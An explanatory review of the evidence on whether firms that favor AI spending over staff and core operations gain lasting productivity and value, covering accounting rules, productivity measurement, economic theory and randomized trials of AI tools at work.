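# Do firms that put money into AI instead of staff and core business build lasting value? Evidence from investment and productivity studies

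## What is being compared and how it is measured

Businesses spend money on artificial intelligence (AI) in the hope of producing more, selling more or cutting costs. They could instead spend it on hiring, training, better management or the ordinary work of making and selling a product. The question is whether firms that favor AI over these other uses end up more productive, more profitable and more valuable. A similar question arose about computers. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists were still arguing in the 2000s over how much companies had gained from them. Interest in the AI version of the question has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No researcher has randomly assigned whole company budgets to AI or to staff, so the evidence comes from trials of single tools, company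 accounts, surveys, share prices and case histories.

### Three kinds of firm

Firms differ enormously in how much they spend on AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 financial executives in the United States, in which the median firm expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together put more than $210 billion into capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, much of it for AI data centers.

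These figures describe different businesses. An AI buyer, such as an insurer or a builder, uses AI to run a business that sells something else. An infrastructure builder puts up data centers and rents out the computing power. An AI product firm, such as OpenAI, sells the AI itself. Some companies fit more than one description: Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, sell AI products and use AI in their own offices. Meta builds on the same scale but does not rent computing power to outsiders, as Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*

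Comparing investment in AI with investment in the core business makes little sense for infrastructure builders and AI product firms, because AI is their core business. The comparison best fits firms that buy AI, which are also the typical firms that Baslandze and colleagues set out to study. Higher profits at a company that rents out chips are weak evidence about whether its customers gain from renting them.

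### What goes into each budget

AI spending is what a firm pays for AI subscriptions, custom AI systems, hardware to run AI, and staff with AI skills. Human capital is the skills and knowledge of a firm's workers, built through hiring, training and experience. Core business spending is what a firm pays to make and sell its existing products and services, including spending on plant, maintenance, quality and management.

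These categories overlap. A course that teaches accountants to use a chatbot belongs under both AI and human capital, and Baslandze and colleagues group AI training with subscriptions in a single category that takes more than half of the surveyed firms' AI budgets. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG applied an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP to 200,000 pages of KPMG's own records of past software migrations, and coding errors fell by half. Rivals can buy the same assistant but not the records, which are an example of organization capital, the durable firm-specific knowledge held in a company's systems, processes and routines. KPMG's staff had produced the records during their ordinary work, so crediting the whole gain to AI spending would leave out the firm's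 earlier spending on that work.

Researchers comparing thousands of firms rarely see AI budgets, so they use indirect measures. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measure AI investment by the share of a firm's employees who have AI skills. Because this measure is itself a form of investment in people, such evidence cannot show that a firm does well by buying AI instead of hiring. Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, use the dates when firms installed AI products. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores the text of annual reports from 1 to 5, which captures what companies tell their investors.

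Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different datasets capture different things and can lead to different conclusions. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Even the wording of a question can change the estimate. Castellacci cites a comparison in which 7% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, while 17% reported using it in any business function.

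### How accounts treat the money

Accountants expense a cost when they deduct all of it from profit at once. They capitalize it when they record an asset and deduct the cost over the asset's useful life. For equipment, the yearly deduction is called depreciation. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip with an assumed life of four years adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses. Assuming a life of eight years halves the annual expense, even though the chip and its price are the same.

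Firms must record training as an expense rather than an asset. Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), which applies in many countries outside the United States, a firm can record an asset only if it controls the future benefits, and it usually has too little control over the skills of its staff, who can leave. American firms must also expense training, even when it accompanies new software, under FASB's *Accounting Standards Update 2025-06* (2025). Cloud software subscriptions also reduce profit over the period they cover. The committee that interprets the international standard regards them as service contracts because the supplier controls the software and decides when to update it.

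A firm can record software it builds for its own use as an asset. Under the American update, it starts to capitalize the cost once management has committed the funding and completion is probable. If the software has novel or unproven features, the firm must wait until coding and testing have resolved the uncertainty, so it may expense its spending on an ambitious custom AI system for a long time. The update takes effect for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2027. According to KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU on software cost accounting* (2026), firms will continue to expense data conversion and maintenance.

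Suppose a firm has $1.2 million to spend. If it trains staff, this year's profit falls by $1.2 million. If it buys servers and assumes they will last six years, profit falls by $200,000 in each of those years. Buying servers therefore makes reported profit $1 million higher in the first year than training would, and $200,000 lower in each of the next five, regardless of what either purchase achieves. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to prefer the servers. A firm that only subscribes to AI tools doesn't get this first-year advantage, because subscription fees, like training costs, reduce profit in the year they cover.

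The useful life that infrastructure builders assume for their AI hardware is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta depreciate it over roughly five or six years, while steel mills and rail tracks were once depreciated over 40 to 45. In a filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon cut the life of some servers from six years to five in January 2025, giving the pace of AI development as a reason. Meta lengthened its estimate the same year, as the National Law Review noted. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology firms will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answers that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal argues that even if a chip still works, the accounting may be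 wrong and the investment may not earn enough.

### Measures of productivity and value

Labor productivity is output per worker, often measured as revenue per employee. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the measured amounts of capital and labor do not explain. Baslandze and colleagues connect the two with a standard production function, Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, A is TFP and a is the share of income that goes to capital. Dividing by L and taking logarithms gives:

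ln(Y/L) = ln A + a ln(K/L)

Output per worker can therefore rise because each worker has more capital, which economists call capital deepening, or because *A* rises. Baslandze and colleagues set *a* to 0.40 in manufacturing and construction, 0.20 in low-skill services, and 0.30 in high-skill services and finance.

An invented consultancy has 100 employees, $20 million in revenue and $10 million in capital, so its revenue per employee is $200,000. The table shows three possible outcomes after the firm buys AI tools, using a = 0.30. Small changes in logarithms are close to percentage changes.

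| What happens | Change in labor productivity | From capital deepening | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm buys subscriptions; revenue rises 3% | 3.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Firm buys $500,000 of servers; revenue rises 3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Firm buys subscriptions; three people leave and revenue stays flat | 3.0% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

In the first row, the whole gain is counted as TFP, as if it had cost nothing, because a subscription never enters K. In the second row, capital per worker rises by 5%, or 0.049 in logarithms. Multiplying that by 0.30 gives about 1.5%, and the rest of the gain is TFP. The third row shows capital deepening at a firm that bought no capital, because fewer workers share its existing capital.

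A study of revenue per employee would not distinguish these three firms from one another, or from a firm that raised its prices by 3% and changed nothing else. Baslandze and colleagues call their own measure "revenue-based" TFP because it can mix real efficiency with higher markups or with changes in what the firm buys from suppliers.

Two other measures assess financial value. Return on invested capital is operating profit after tax, divided by the money that owners and lenders have put into the business. If the consultancy earns $1.2 million on $10 million, its return is 12%. It creates value only if this return exceeds what its investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk (the cost of capital). Tobin's q is a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If the consultancy is worth $15 million to investors and its assets would cost $10 million to replace, its q is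 1.5.

In practice, q and return on assets both depend on a count of assets that leaves out training and most organization capital. A firm that invests heavily in its people can have a high q and a high return partly because accountants never recorded that investment as an asset. Market value also reflects expectations, so q can jump when a firm announces an AI project, before the project has earned anything.

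### Average and marginal returns

A manager dividing a budget needs to know the marginal return, which is what the next dollar would earn in each use. Most studies instead report averages, because they compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, or relate AI use to growth across a whole sample.

The average return on AI spending can differ widely from the return on the last dollars spent. Suppose the consultancy spends $300,000 on AI subscriptions that bring in $390,000 before subtracting their cost, an average of $1.30 per dollar. The first $100,000 went to programmers and brought in $220,000. The second brought in $120,000. The third bought licenses for people who seldom open the tool and brought in $50,000. If another $100,000 of training would bring in $115,000, the firm should move the third $100,000 to training, even though AI spending is profitable on average. The budget is well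 balanced when the last dollar spent on each use brings in the same amount. AI and training may also be complements, meaning that spending on each raises the return on the other. In that case, cutting training to pay for AI would lower the return on AI.

### Selection and instrumental variables

Firms choose whether to buy AI, and those that do may already differ from those that don't, for example by being better run (the selection problem). *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports that public companies with more accumulated spending per employee on overhead, research and software were more likely to adopt OpenAI's product for businesses. Only the link with research stayed statistically clear when technology and research-heavy firms were excluded. If adopters later grow faster, their earlier spending, rather than AI, may be the cause.

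Economists often deal with selection by finding an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing AI use. For example, a vendor might offer AI tools at half price to every firm whose tax number ends in an even digit. Suppose 30% of the even-numbered firms buy, against 10% of the others. The digit has nothing to do with good management, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If revenue per employee is 1% higher in the even-numbered group, the extra 20 percentage points of adoption must account for it. The estimated effect on a firm that adopted because of the discount is then 1% divided by 0.20, or 5%. The digit would be a bad instrument for studying profit, because the discount itself saves money for every firm that uses it.

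Babina and colleagues use firms' past hiring from universities strong in AI research as an instrument, reasoning that these firms could later recruit AI graduates more easily. Such graduates might also be better in other ways, so the researchers checked that the universities' general ranking and strength in computer science did not drive the results. Controlling for selection can change a study's findings. In work by Calvino and Fontanelli that Castellacci cites, productivity gains remain after such controls for firms that develop their own AI but not for firms that buy it.

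### Three tests of lasting value

A gain in productivity or profit counts as lasting value if it persists after the spending ends and after rivals have the same tools, and if it leaves a profit after all costs.

If the consultancy cancels its subscriptions and revenue per employee drops back to $200,000, the gain lasted only as long as the firm paid for the tools. Part of the gain may remain if it used the tools to redesign how it prices and staffs its projects. Telling these cases apart takes years of data, and the longer records mostly concern older technology. The main results of Babina and colleagues, for example, cover 2010 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed.

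A firm can become more productive with AI and still lose the financial gain to competition. Castellacci observes that standard AI tools for dealing with customers give a firm no advantage because its competitors have the same ones; firms adopt them to avoid falling behind. If the consultancy's rivals bought the same tools and cut their fees, it would have to cut its own. Its staff would still get through more work than before, but clients would get the benefit, and revenue per employee would show little of it.

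The last test is whether the extra revenue exceeds all the added costs, though few studies have the figures for it. The consultancy's extra revenue was $600,000, of which $210,000 went to travel, subcontractors and other costs of the added work. That leaves the $390,000 used above, or $90,000 after paying $300,000 for the subscriptions. If staff also spent $120,000 of paid time learning the tools and checking their output, the firm lost $30,000 on the project, even though it raised labor productivity by 3%.

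## What economic theory predicts

### The allocation rule

The rule for a well-balanced budget, that the last dollar spent on each use should earn the same amount, can be written as an equation. If a firm divides its budget between AI spending, *a*, and human capital, *h*, and earns a return R(a, h), the best division satisfies

∂R/∂a = ∂R/∂h

If an extra dollar spent on AI would earn more than an extra dollar spent on training, the firm should move money from training to AI. The gap between the two returns usually narrows as the firm moves money, because it funds its most promising AI projects first and cuts its least useful courses first.

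The rule gives no general reason to favor AI or people. Shifting money toward AI helps a firm that has spent too little on it but hurts one that already divides its budget well. Firms also differ in how much use they have for AI, so even if every firm followed the rule exactly, some would spend far more on AI than others, and the rest would not gain by copying them.

A firm comparing investments has to count returns in later years. An AI subscription might bring in $1.30 per dollar spent this year and nothing afterward, while a training course brings in 40 cents per dollar this year. If the benefit of the course shrinks by a quarter each year as trained staff leave, it eventually brings in a total of $1.60. A firm that discounts later income at 10% a year would value those returns at about $1.26, slightly less than the subscription. The choice can depend on staff turnover as much as on the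 quality of the AI.

### Complements

The rule is harder to follow when AI and training are complements. Suppose an AI program and a training program would each cost the 100-person consultancy $400,000 a year. The table shows invented results and leaves out the other costs of added work.

| Spending | Output | Program cost | Output minus program cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20.0 million | $0 | $20.0 million |
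| AI only | $20.2 million | $0.4 million | $19.8 million |
| Training only | $20.3 million | $0.4 million | $19.9 million |
| Both | $21.2 million | $0.8 million | $20.4 million |

Each program loses money by itself, so a manager who tried them one at a time would reject both. Together they add $1.2 million, which is $700,000 more than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody can say how much of the gain belongs to AI, because in the table AI adds $200,000 at a firm without training and $900,000 at a firm with it.

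If output with both programs were only $20.4 million, AI and training would be substitutes, meaning each would lower the return on the other. This can happen when an AI tool supplies knowledge that a training course used to teach. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (Choo, 2026) cites a customer service assistant that could help less experienced workers draw on established knowledge.

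The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the theory of complements and applied it to factories in *Complementarities and fit strategy, structure, and organizational change in manufacturing* (1995). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change*, they showed mathematically that interactions among the parts of a complex new system can make it impossible to introduce the system through decentralized decisions. In the consultancy, if each department decided separately, the technology department would turn down the AI program and the personnel department would turn down the training, so somebody has to plan the two together for the firm to profit from having both.

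Complements can also hold back a well-run firm. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organizations, notes that close links among a firm's practices may make the firm harder to change. If the consultancy's pricing, staffing and training already fit one another, changing one to suit an AI tool may disrupt the others.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) tested the theory in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. They examined whether more information technology, reorganized work, and new products and services were complements at American firms. If so, firms with more of one should want more of the others, and firms that combined them should be more productive than the separate effects would imply. Data on what firms bought and how productive they were both suggested that all three were complements. Firms that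 made the changes also tended to use more skilled labor, and information technology had a larger effect on the demand for labor when firms combined it with particular organizational investments.

Good management could produce the same pattern, because a capable manager might buy computers, reorganize work and raise output even if none of these made the others more valuable. Later evidence is also less clear-cut. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, by Dostie and Jayaraman, reports large returns to computer use but concludes that computers and organizational redesign may be either complements or substitutes. A firm also doesn't have to build every complement itself. Choo cites research on advanced internet technology which found that expertise in a firm's city could substitute for some of the firm's own resources. For example, a consultancy in a large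 city might hire outside specialists instead of training its staff.

Firms may still spend too little on complements to AI. In the model in *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), workplace design multiplies the benefit of a given amount of AI, and the multiplier is larger where more of the staff do work that AI can assist. The model predicts that each firm will underinvest in this design because workers can take their skills to rivals, know-how spreads to other firms, and outsiders share the benefits of better health at work. A firm can also get stuck in an "automation trap", where redesigning work isn't worthwhile because too few staff have suitable skills, and building those skills isn't worthwhile because too little work has been redesigned. The supporting data, from a survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturers, show only that firms with better management practices tend to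 innovate more.

### The productivity J-curve

If AI needs complements, a firm has to build them before it gets most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this delay distorts measured productivity. The distortion arises with technologies that have uses throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers, because firms must train workers and redesign processes to benefit from these technologies, but accountants record few of the results as assets.

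Suppose the consultancy takes 10 of its 100 employees off client work for two years to organize its old project records and redesign how it prices jobs with AI. Each employee normally brings in $200,000.

| Year | Staff on the project | Revenue if it works | Revenue if it fails | Measured TFP if it works, against year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | $18.0 million | $18.0 million | −10% |
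| 2 | 10 | $18.0 million | $18.0 million | −10% |
| 3 onward | 0 | $20.8 million | $20.0 million | +4% |

In each of the first two years, the firm gives up $2 million of revenue to build something worth $2 million. Its true output is still $20 million, but the accounts show $18 million produced by the same staff and equipment, so measured TFP falls by 10%. From the third year, everyone is back on client work, and the finished system adds $800,000 a year to revenue. True TFP is the same throughout, but measured TFP is now 4% above its starting level because the firm's recorded capital excludes the $4 million of assets producing the extra revenue.

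Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in measured growth with an equation that, for one type of investment, is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

In this equation, λ/z is the full value created by one dollar of recorded investment, including the hidden assets that accompany it. zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of output, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and capital. Suppose every dollar of AI equipment comes with $2 of hidden assets, so λ/z is 3, and AI equipment takes 2% of output. If investment grows by 40% a year while capital grows by 10%, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.30, or 1.2 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5% while capital still grows by 10%, measured growth is too high by 0.2 percentage points. The error disappears when investment and capital grow at the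 same rate.

To estimate the hidden assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the market values of American public companies with their recorded assets and accumulated spending. In their simplest comparison, a dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, and a dollar of accumulated research spending with about $2.90. The second figure fell to about $2.05 once they separately counted accumulated spending on sales and administration, an indirect measure of organization capital. Applying the method to computer hardware and software, they estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. They had much less evidence on AI, whose effects they described at the time as small but growing.

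This method assumes that investors value companies correctly. If enthusiasm for AI pushed share prices too high, the excess would look like hidden capital.

The more serious weakness is that, for two years in the table, a firm wasting its money has exactly the same revenue and measured TFP as one building a valuable system. A manager with poor results can therefore always say that the gains are still to come. As Choo points out, weak early performance is no reason to assume that gains will follow.

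Project records could help distinguish the two firms by showing whether the ten employees had produced organized records and a working pricing method, and whether other staff were using them. If the consultancy introduced the method in some offices before others, it could compare revenue per hour between the two groups. It could also set a date in advance by which revenue should recover. The strongest evidence would be output that stays higher after the development work ends, but collecting that evidence takes years.

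Even a true J-curve does not show that AI was the best use of the money. In the model, a firm follows the allocation rule and builds hidden assets until the last dollar spent on them adds just one dollar of value. The later rise in measured productivity is the return on that earlier spending, and the same $4 million might have earned more elsewhere.

### Imitation and the falling price of AI

An AI project that works may raise profit only briefly. Suppose an AI tool cuts a consultancy's cost for a typical job from $90,000 to $80,000 while the client pays $100,000. Profit on the job doubles to $20,000. Once rivals buy the same tool, they can bid $90,000 and still make the old $10,000 profit. The consultancy then has to match their price, and the saving goes to the client.

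A firm's profit lasts only if it has something its rivals cannot quickly obtain. Choo draws on the management scholar David Teece, who argued that the profit from an invention often depends on complementary assets such as manufacturing and distribution. The J-curve model adds another barrier to imitation, because firms must give up increasing amounts of output to build capital faster. A rival with the same AI subscription might therefore need two years to reproduce the consultancy's organized records and pricing method, or pay much more to do it in six months.

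Capability that a firm buys stops being scarce much sooner. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. They found the cheapest way to reach various scores on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of graduate-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

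The cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium before competition sets in. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. A firm whose only advantage is access to a certain level of AI should therefore expect to lose that advantage quickly.

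The bill for finished work may fall much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined more than 21,000 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and the amount of text they process grew faster than its price fell. The estimate of the yearly decline also depends on which benchmarks are included. Dropping those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points.

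Keeping up with the best AI models can become more expensive over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of a fixed level of performance fell. A rich firm could stay ahead of poorer rivals by always buying the newest model, but it would lose that advantage once it stopped.

### The case for putting AI first

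In some models, a firm can profit from replacing labor even if it trains nobody. Task models, such as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's, divide production into tasks and assign each one to people or machines, whichever costs less. Suppose a consultancy spends $1.2 million a year on staff time for preparing routine reports, and AI can produce equally good ones for $200,000, including the cost of checking them. Automating the reports saves $1 million a year. Courses in report writing then lose most of their value, so assigning tasks this way also leads the firm to move money from training to AI.

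The size of the saving matters more than the number of jobs replaced. If the AI and the checking cost $1.1 million, the consultancy would save only $100,000, even though just as many people would have left. If rivals can buy the same AI, competition may also force firms to pass the saving on to clients through lower prices. A firm that refused to automate would then have to match those prices while still paying for the staff.

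Firms may also benefit from starting early. Choo describes Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognize, absorb and apply outside knowledge. This ability depends on what the firm already knows and grows with the firm's own research. A firm that experiments with AI now may therefore be better at choosing and using later tools than a rival that waits for lower prices. The same argument favors keeping experienced people, because they take much of what the firm has learned with them when they leave.

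Whether a firm should wait to invest depends on how much of the project's cost is AI. Suppose a project will bring in $150,000 a year and needs $100,000 of AI processing and $400,000 of staff time to redesign work. If the price of AI falls to one-thirteenth of its current level within a year, waiting that year saves about $92,000 but gives up $150,000, so the firm should start now. If the AI instead costs $400,000 and the staff time $100,000, waiting saves about $369,000 and is the better choice. When AI prices are falling rapidly, a firm therefore benefits from doing the slow, human part of a project early and buying the computing late. If the price per completed task has stopped falling, as Zhu found, waiting saves nothing in either case.

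### When AI-heavy firms win

A firm's best mix of people and AI may change as AI improves. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, treats the task models as special cases of a broader model in which people and copies of an AI system form competing firms. Workers differ in competence (their skill at tasks) and coordination (how well they work with others). Competence raises a firm's output at any size, while coordination determines how large the firm can grow before adding members lowers output per worker.

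Imas and colleagues give an example in which coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which is low if either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. Six coders working together produce 5.0 units each, while a mixed team of six produces 13.8 each with the same individual skills.

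This explains how people can keep their jobs when firms have access to an AI system that is better than the average person. An AI system that matches the average standalone person has a competence of about 1.7, and a firm made only of its copies has the same weakness in every copy. When Imas and colleagues add such a system at a cost of 1 unit per copy, all 14 people keep their jobs. However, the copies expand output and lower its price, so people earn less. Specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90.

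When the AI's task skills rise above those of every human, the best size for an AI firm stays at about seven copies of the AI. People who coordinate well become more valuable relative to specialists, because they raise the output of increasingly capable copies. But if the AI's coordination skill passes a threshold, each added copy raises the output of all the others, so the larger firm always has lower unit costs. A single giant AI firm then takes over in a sufficiently large market, while human and mixed firms can survive in a small niche.

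Human jobs can disappear well before that threshold. In one version, Imas and colleagues hold the AI's task skills fixed and gradually raise its coordination from 0.80, on a scale where 1 is the threshold for giant firms. At about 0.85, firms made only of AI become cheaper than firms made only of people, and employment of specialists drops from twelve to zero. In another version, people already work alongside AI, and a mixed firm gradually employs fewer specialists as the AI's task skills improve. An established company could handle this gradual change by adjusting its budget each year. If the change is sudden, training specialists for the existing business could be a poor investment, even if it had paid well until then.

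Imas and colleagues consider current AI fairly poor at coordination. They cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. They also stress that their scenarios are not forecasts and that the numbers in the example are illustrative. The model assumes that competition leaves active firms with no profit above their costs, so an AI-heavy firm can win the whole market without giving its owners an unusual return.

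### Predictions that differ

The theories disagree about which firms should gain, how soon, and what should happen once rivals have the same tools.

| Theory | Firms with the largest productivity gains | Timing | After rivals buy the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human capital are complements | Those that combine AI with training and reorganization | Measured productivity dips, then rises | Profit lasts where rivals cannot quickly copy the complements |
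| AI replaces labor in tasks | Those with many costly tasks that AI can do cheaply, whether or not they train staff | Soon after installation | Prices fall and customers receive most of the saving |
| Early use builds knowledge | Those that started earlier, even among firms with identical tools today | The lead grows with experience | Early users keep an advantage until others catch up |
| AI coordination improves | AI-heavy firms, especially in large markets | Little change in firm size, then rapid growth of AI-heavy firms | The largest AI firms displace others without earning unusual profit |

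The first two theories both predict that AI users can become more productive, so telling the theories apart requires data on training as well as AI. If AI and training are complements, cutting the training budget to pay for AI should reduce the gain from AI, but the cut should make little difference if AI only replaces labor in routine tasks.

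## Randomized trials of AI tools, training and better management

Randomized trials assign an AI tool, a training course or a consultant at random, so those who get it should otherwise resemble those who don't. This removes the selection problem. Trials of AI mostly cover individual workers over a few months. The management and training trials described below took place in Indian factories, and one has results after nine years.

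### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the largest studies of AI at work, followed a gradual rollout rather than a randomized trial. It covered 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on an OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average followed about 38% of them.

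Managers decided which agents got the AI assistant and when. Before getting it, those agents were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each agent's output after receiving the assistant with the change over the same months among agents without it. The estimated gain in output was 24% before accounting for lasting differences between agents, and 15% after accounting for each agent's usual performance and experience.

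The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 workers. The researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, but the 22 workers who received the tool showed a similar gain over colleagues who did not have it yet.

With the AI assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Agents using the assistant did as well after two months on the job as agents without it did after more than six. Learning faster is valuable in this industry because an estimated 60% of agents leave each year, and each departure costs the employer $10,000 to $20,000.

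In this job, AI partly replaced experience, but it relied on experienced people. Its developer had trained it on past conversations and marked those of the company's top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the tool may have fewer good answers to learn from if the best agents start accepting its suggestions instead of writing their own replies.

The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and lasted until the data ended, about five months after agents received the tool. During outages, when the tool made no suggestions, agents still worked faster than they had before they first used it, especially those who had used it longest. They had apparently learned from it, but the outages were too short to show how long the learning would last.

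*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Some support agents received an AI assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution. On average, these agents finished chats sooner and got higher customer ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents gained most, while among the top fifth, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose.

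Agents handled several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that had been working well. Drift back toward the average can't explain the decline, because equally well-rated agents in the control group would have drifted too. A company that looked only at average speed and ratings would have given the assistant to everyone, including the agents whose work it made worse.

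### Programming

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The companies gave a random subset access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a developer typed. Some of them did not use it, so the researchers used random assignment as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of using it.

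The tool increased the number of tasks developers completed by an estimated 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that less experienced developers took up the tool more readily and gained more from it.

The researchers counted a task as complete when a developer finished a pull request, a package of code changes submitted for others to review. That count can rise if developers split the same work into smaller packages. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research through March 2026, reports that the success rate of attempts to build working software from the code fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests lower quality.

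The research group METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. A firm that judges its AI tools by asking staff how much time they save could therefore believe the tools speed up work when they slow it down.

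METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include no effect.

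METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Some worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026, but its data are weak evidence of how much.

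Working faster with AI can also mean learning less. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2025), in which 52 software engineers learned to use unfamiliar programming tools. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been chance, and scored 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for the others. Engineers who handed the whole task to the AI tended to score lowest, while those who asked it to explain the code did much better. The support agents had learned from their assistant, so AI can build or erode human capital, depending on how people use it.

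### Trials with whole businesses

Resolving more chats or finishing more code doesn't guarantee higher profit. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured revenue and profit directly in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms, whose monthly profits mostly ranged from about $15 to $340. A randomly chosen group got free use of an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five pieces of advice. The rest got written business guides, which almost none of them used, so the trial compared AI advice with very little help rather than with a good training course.

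Over the next two months, the assistant had no clear average effect on a combined index of revenue and profit. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, which is consistent with either slight harm or a gain as large as some business training programs achieve.

The average hid a split. Businesses that had been performing below the median did about 8% worse with the assistant, while those above it did about 15% better. The published version by Otis and colleagues puts the loss at nearly 10%. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain: in an earlier draft by Otis and colleagues, the p-values were 0.007 and 0.07. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect.)

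Weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker businesses tended to choose generic suggestions, such as lowering prices and buying advertising, which can reduce revenue or raise costs. Stronger ones chose specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or a popular new detergent for a car wash. This explanation is less certain than the difference in results between the two groups, because the researchers planned that comparison in advance but reached the explanation afterward. Their earlier draft had instead suggested that weaker businesses asked for help with harder problems.

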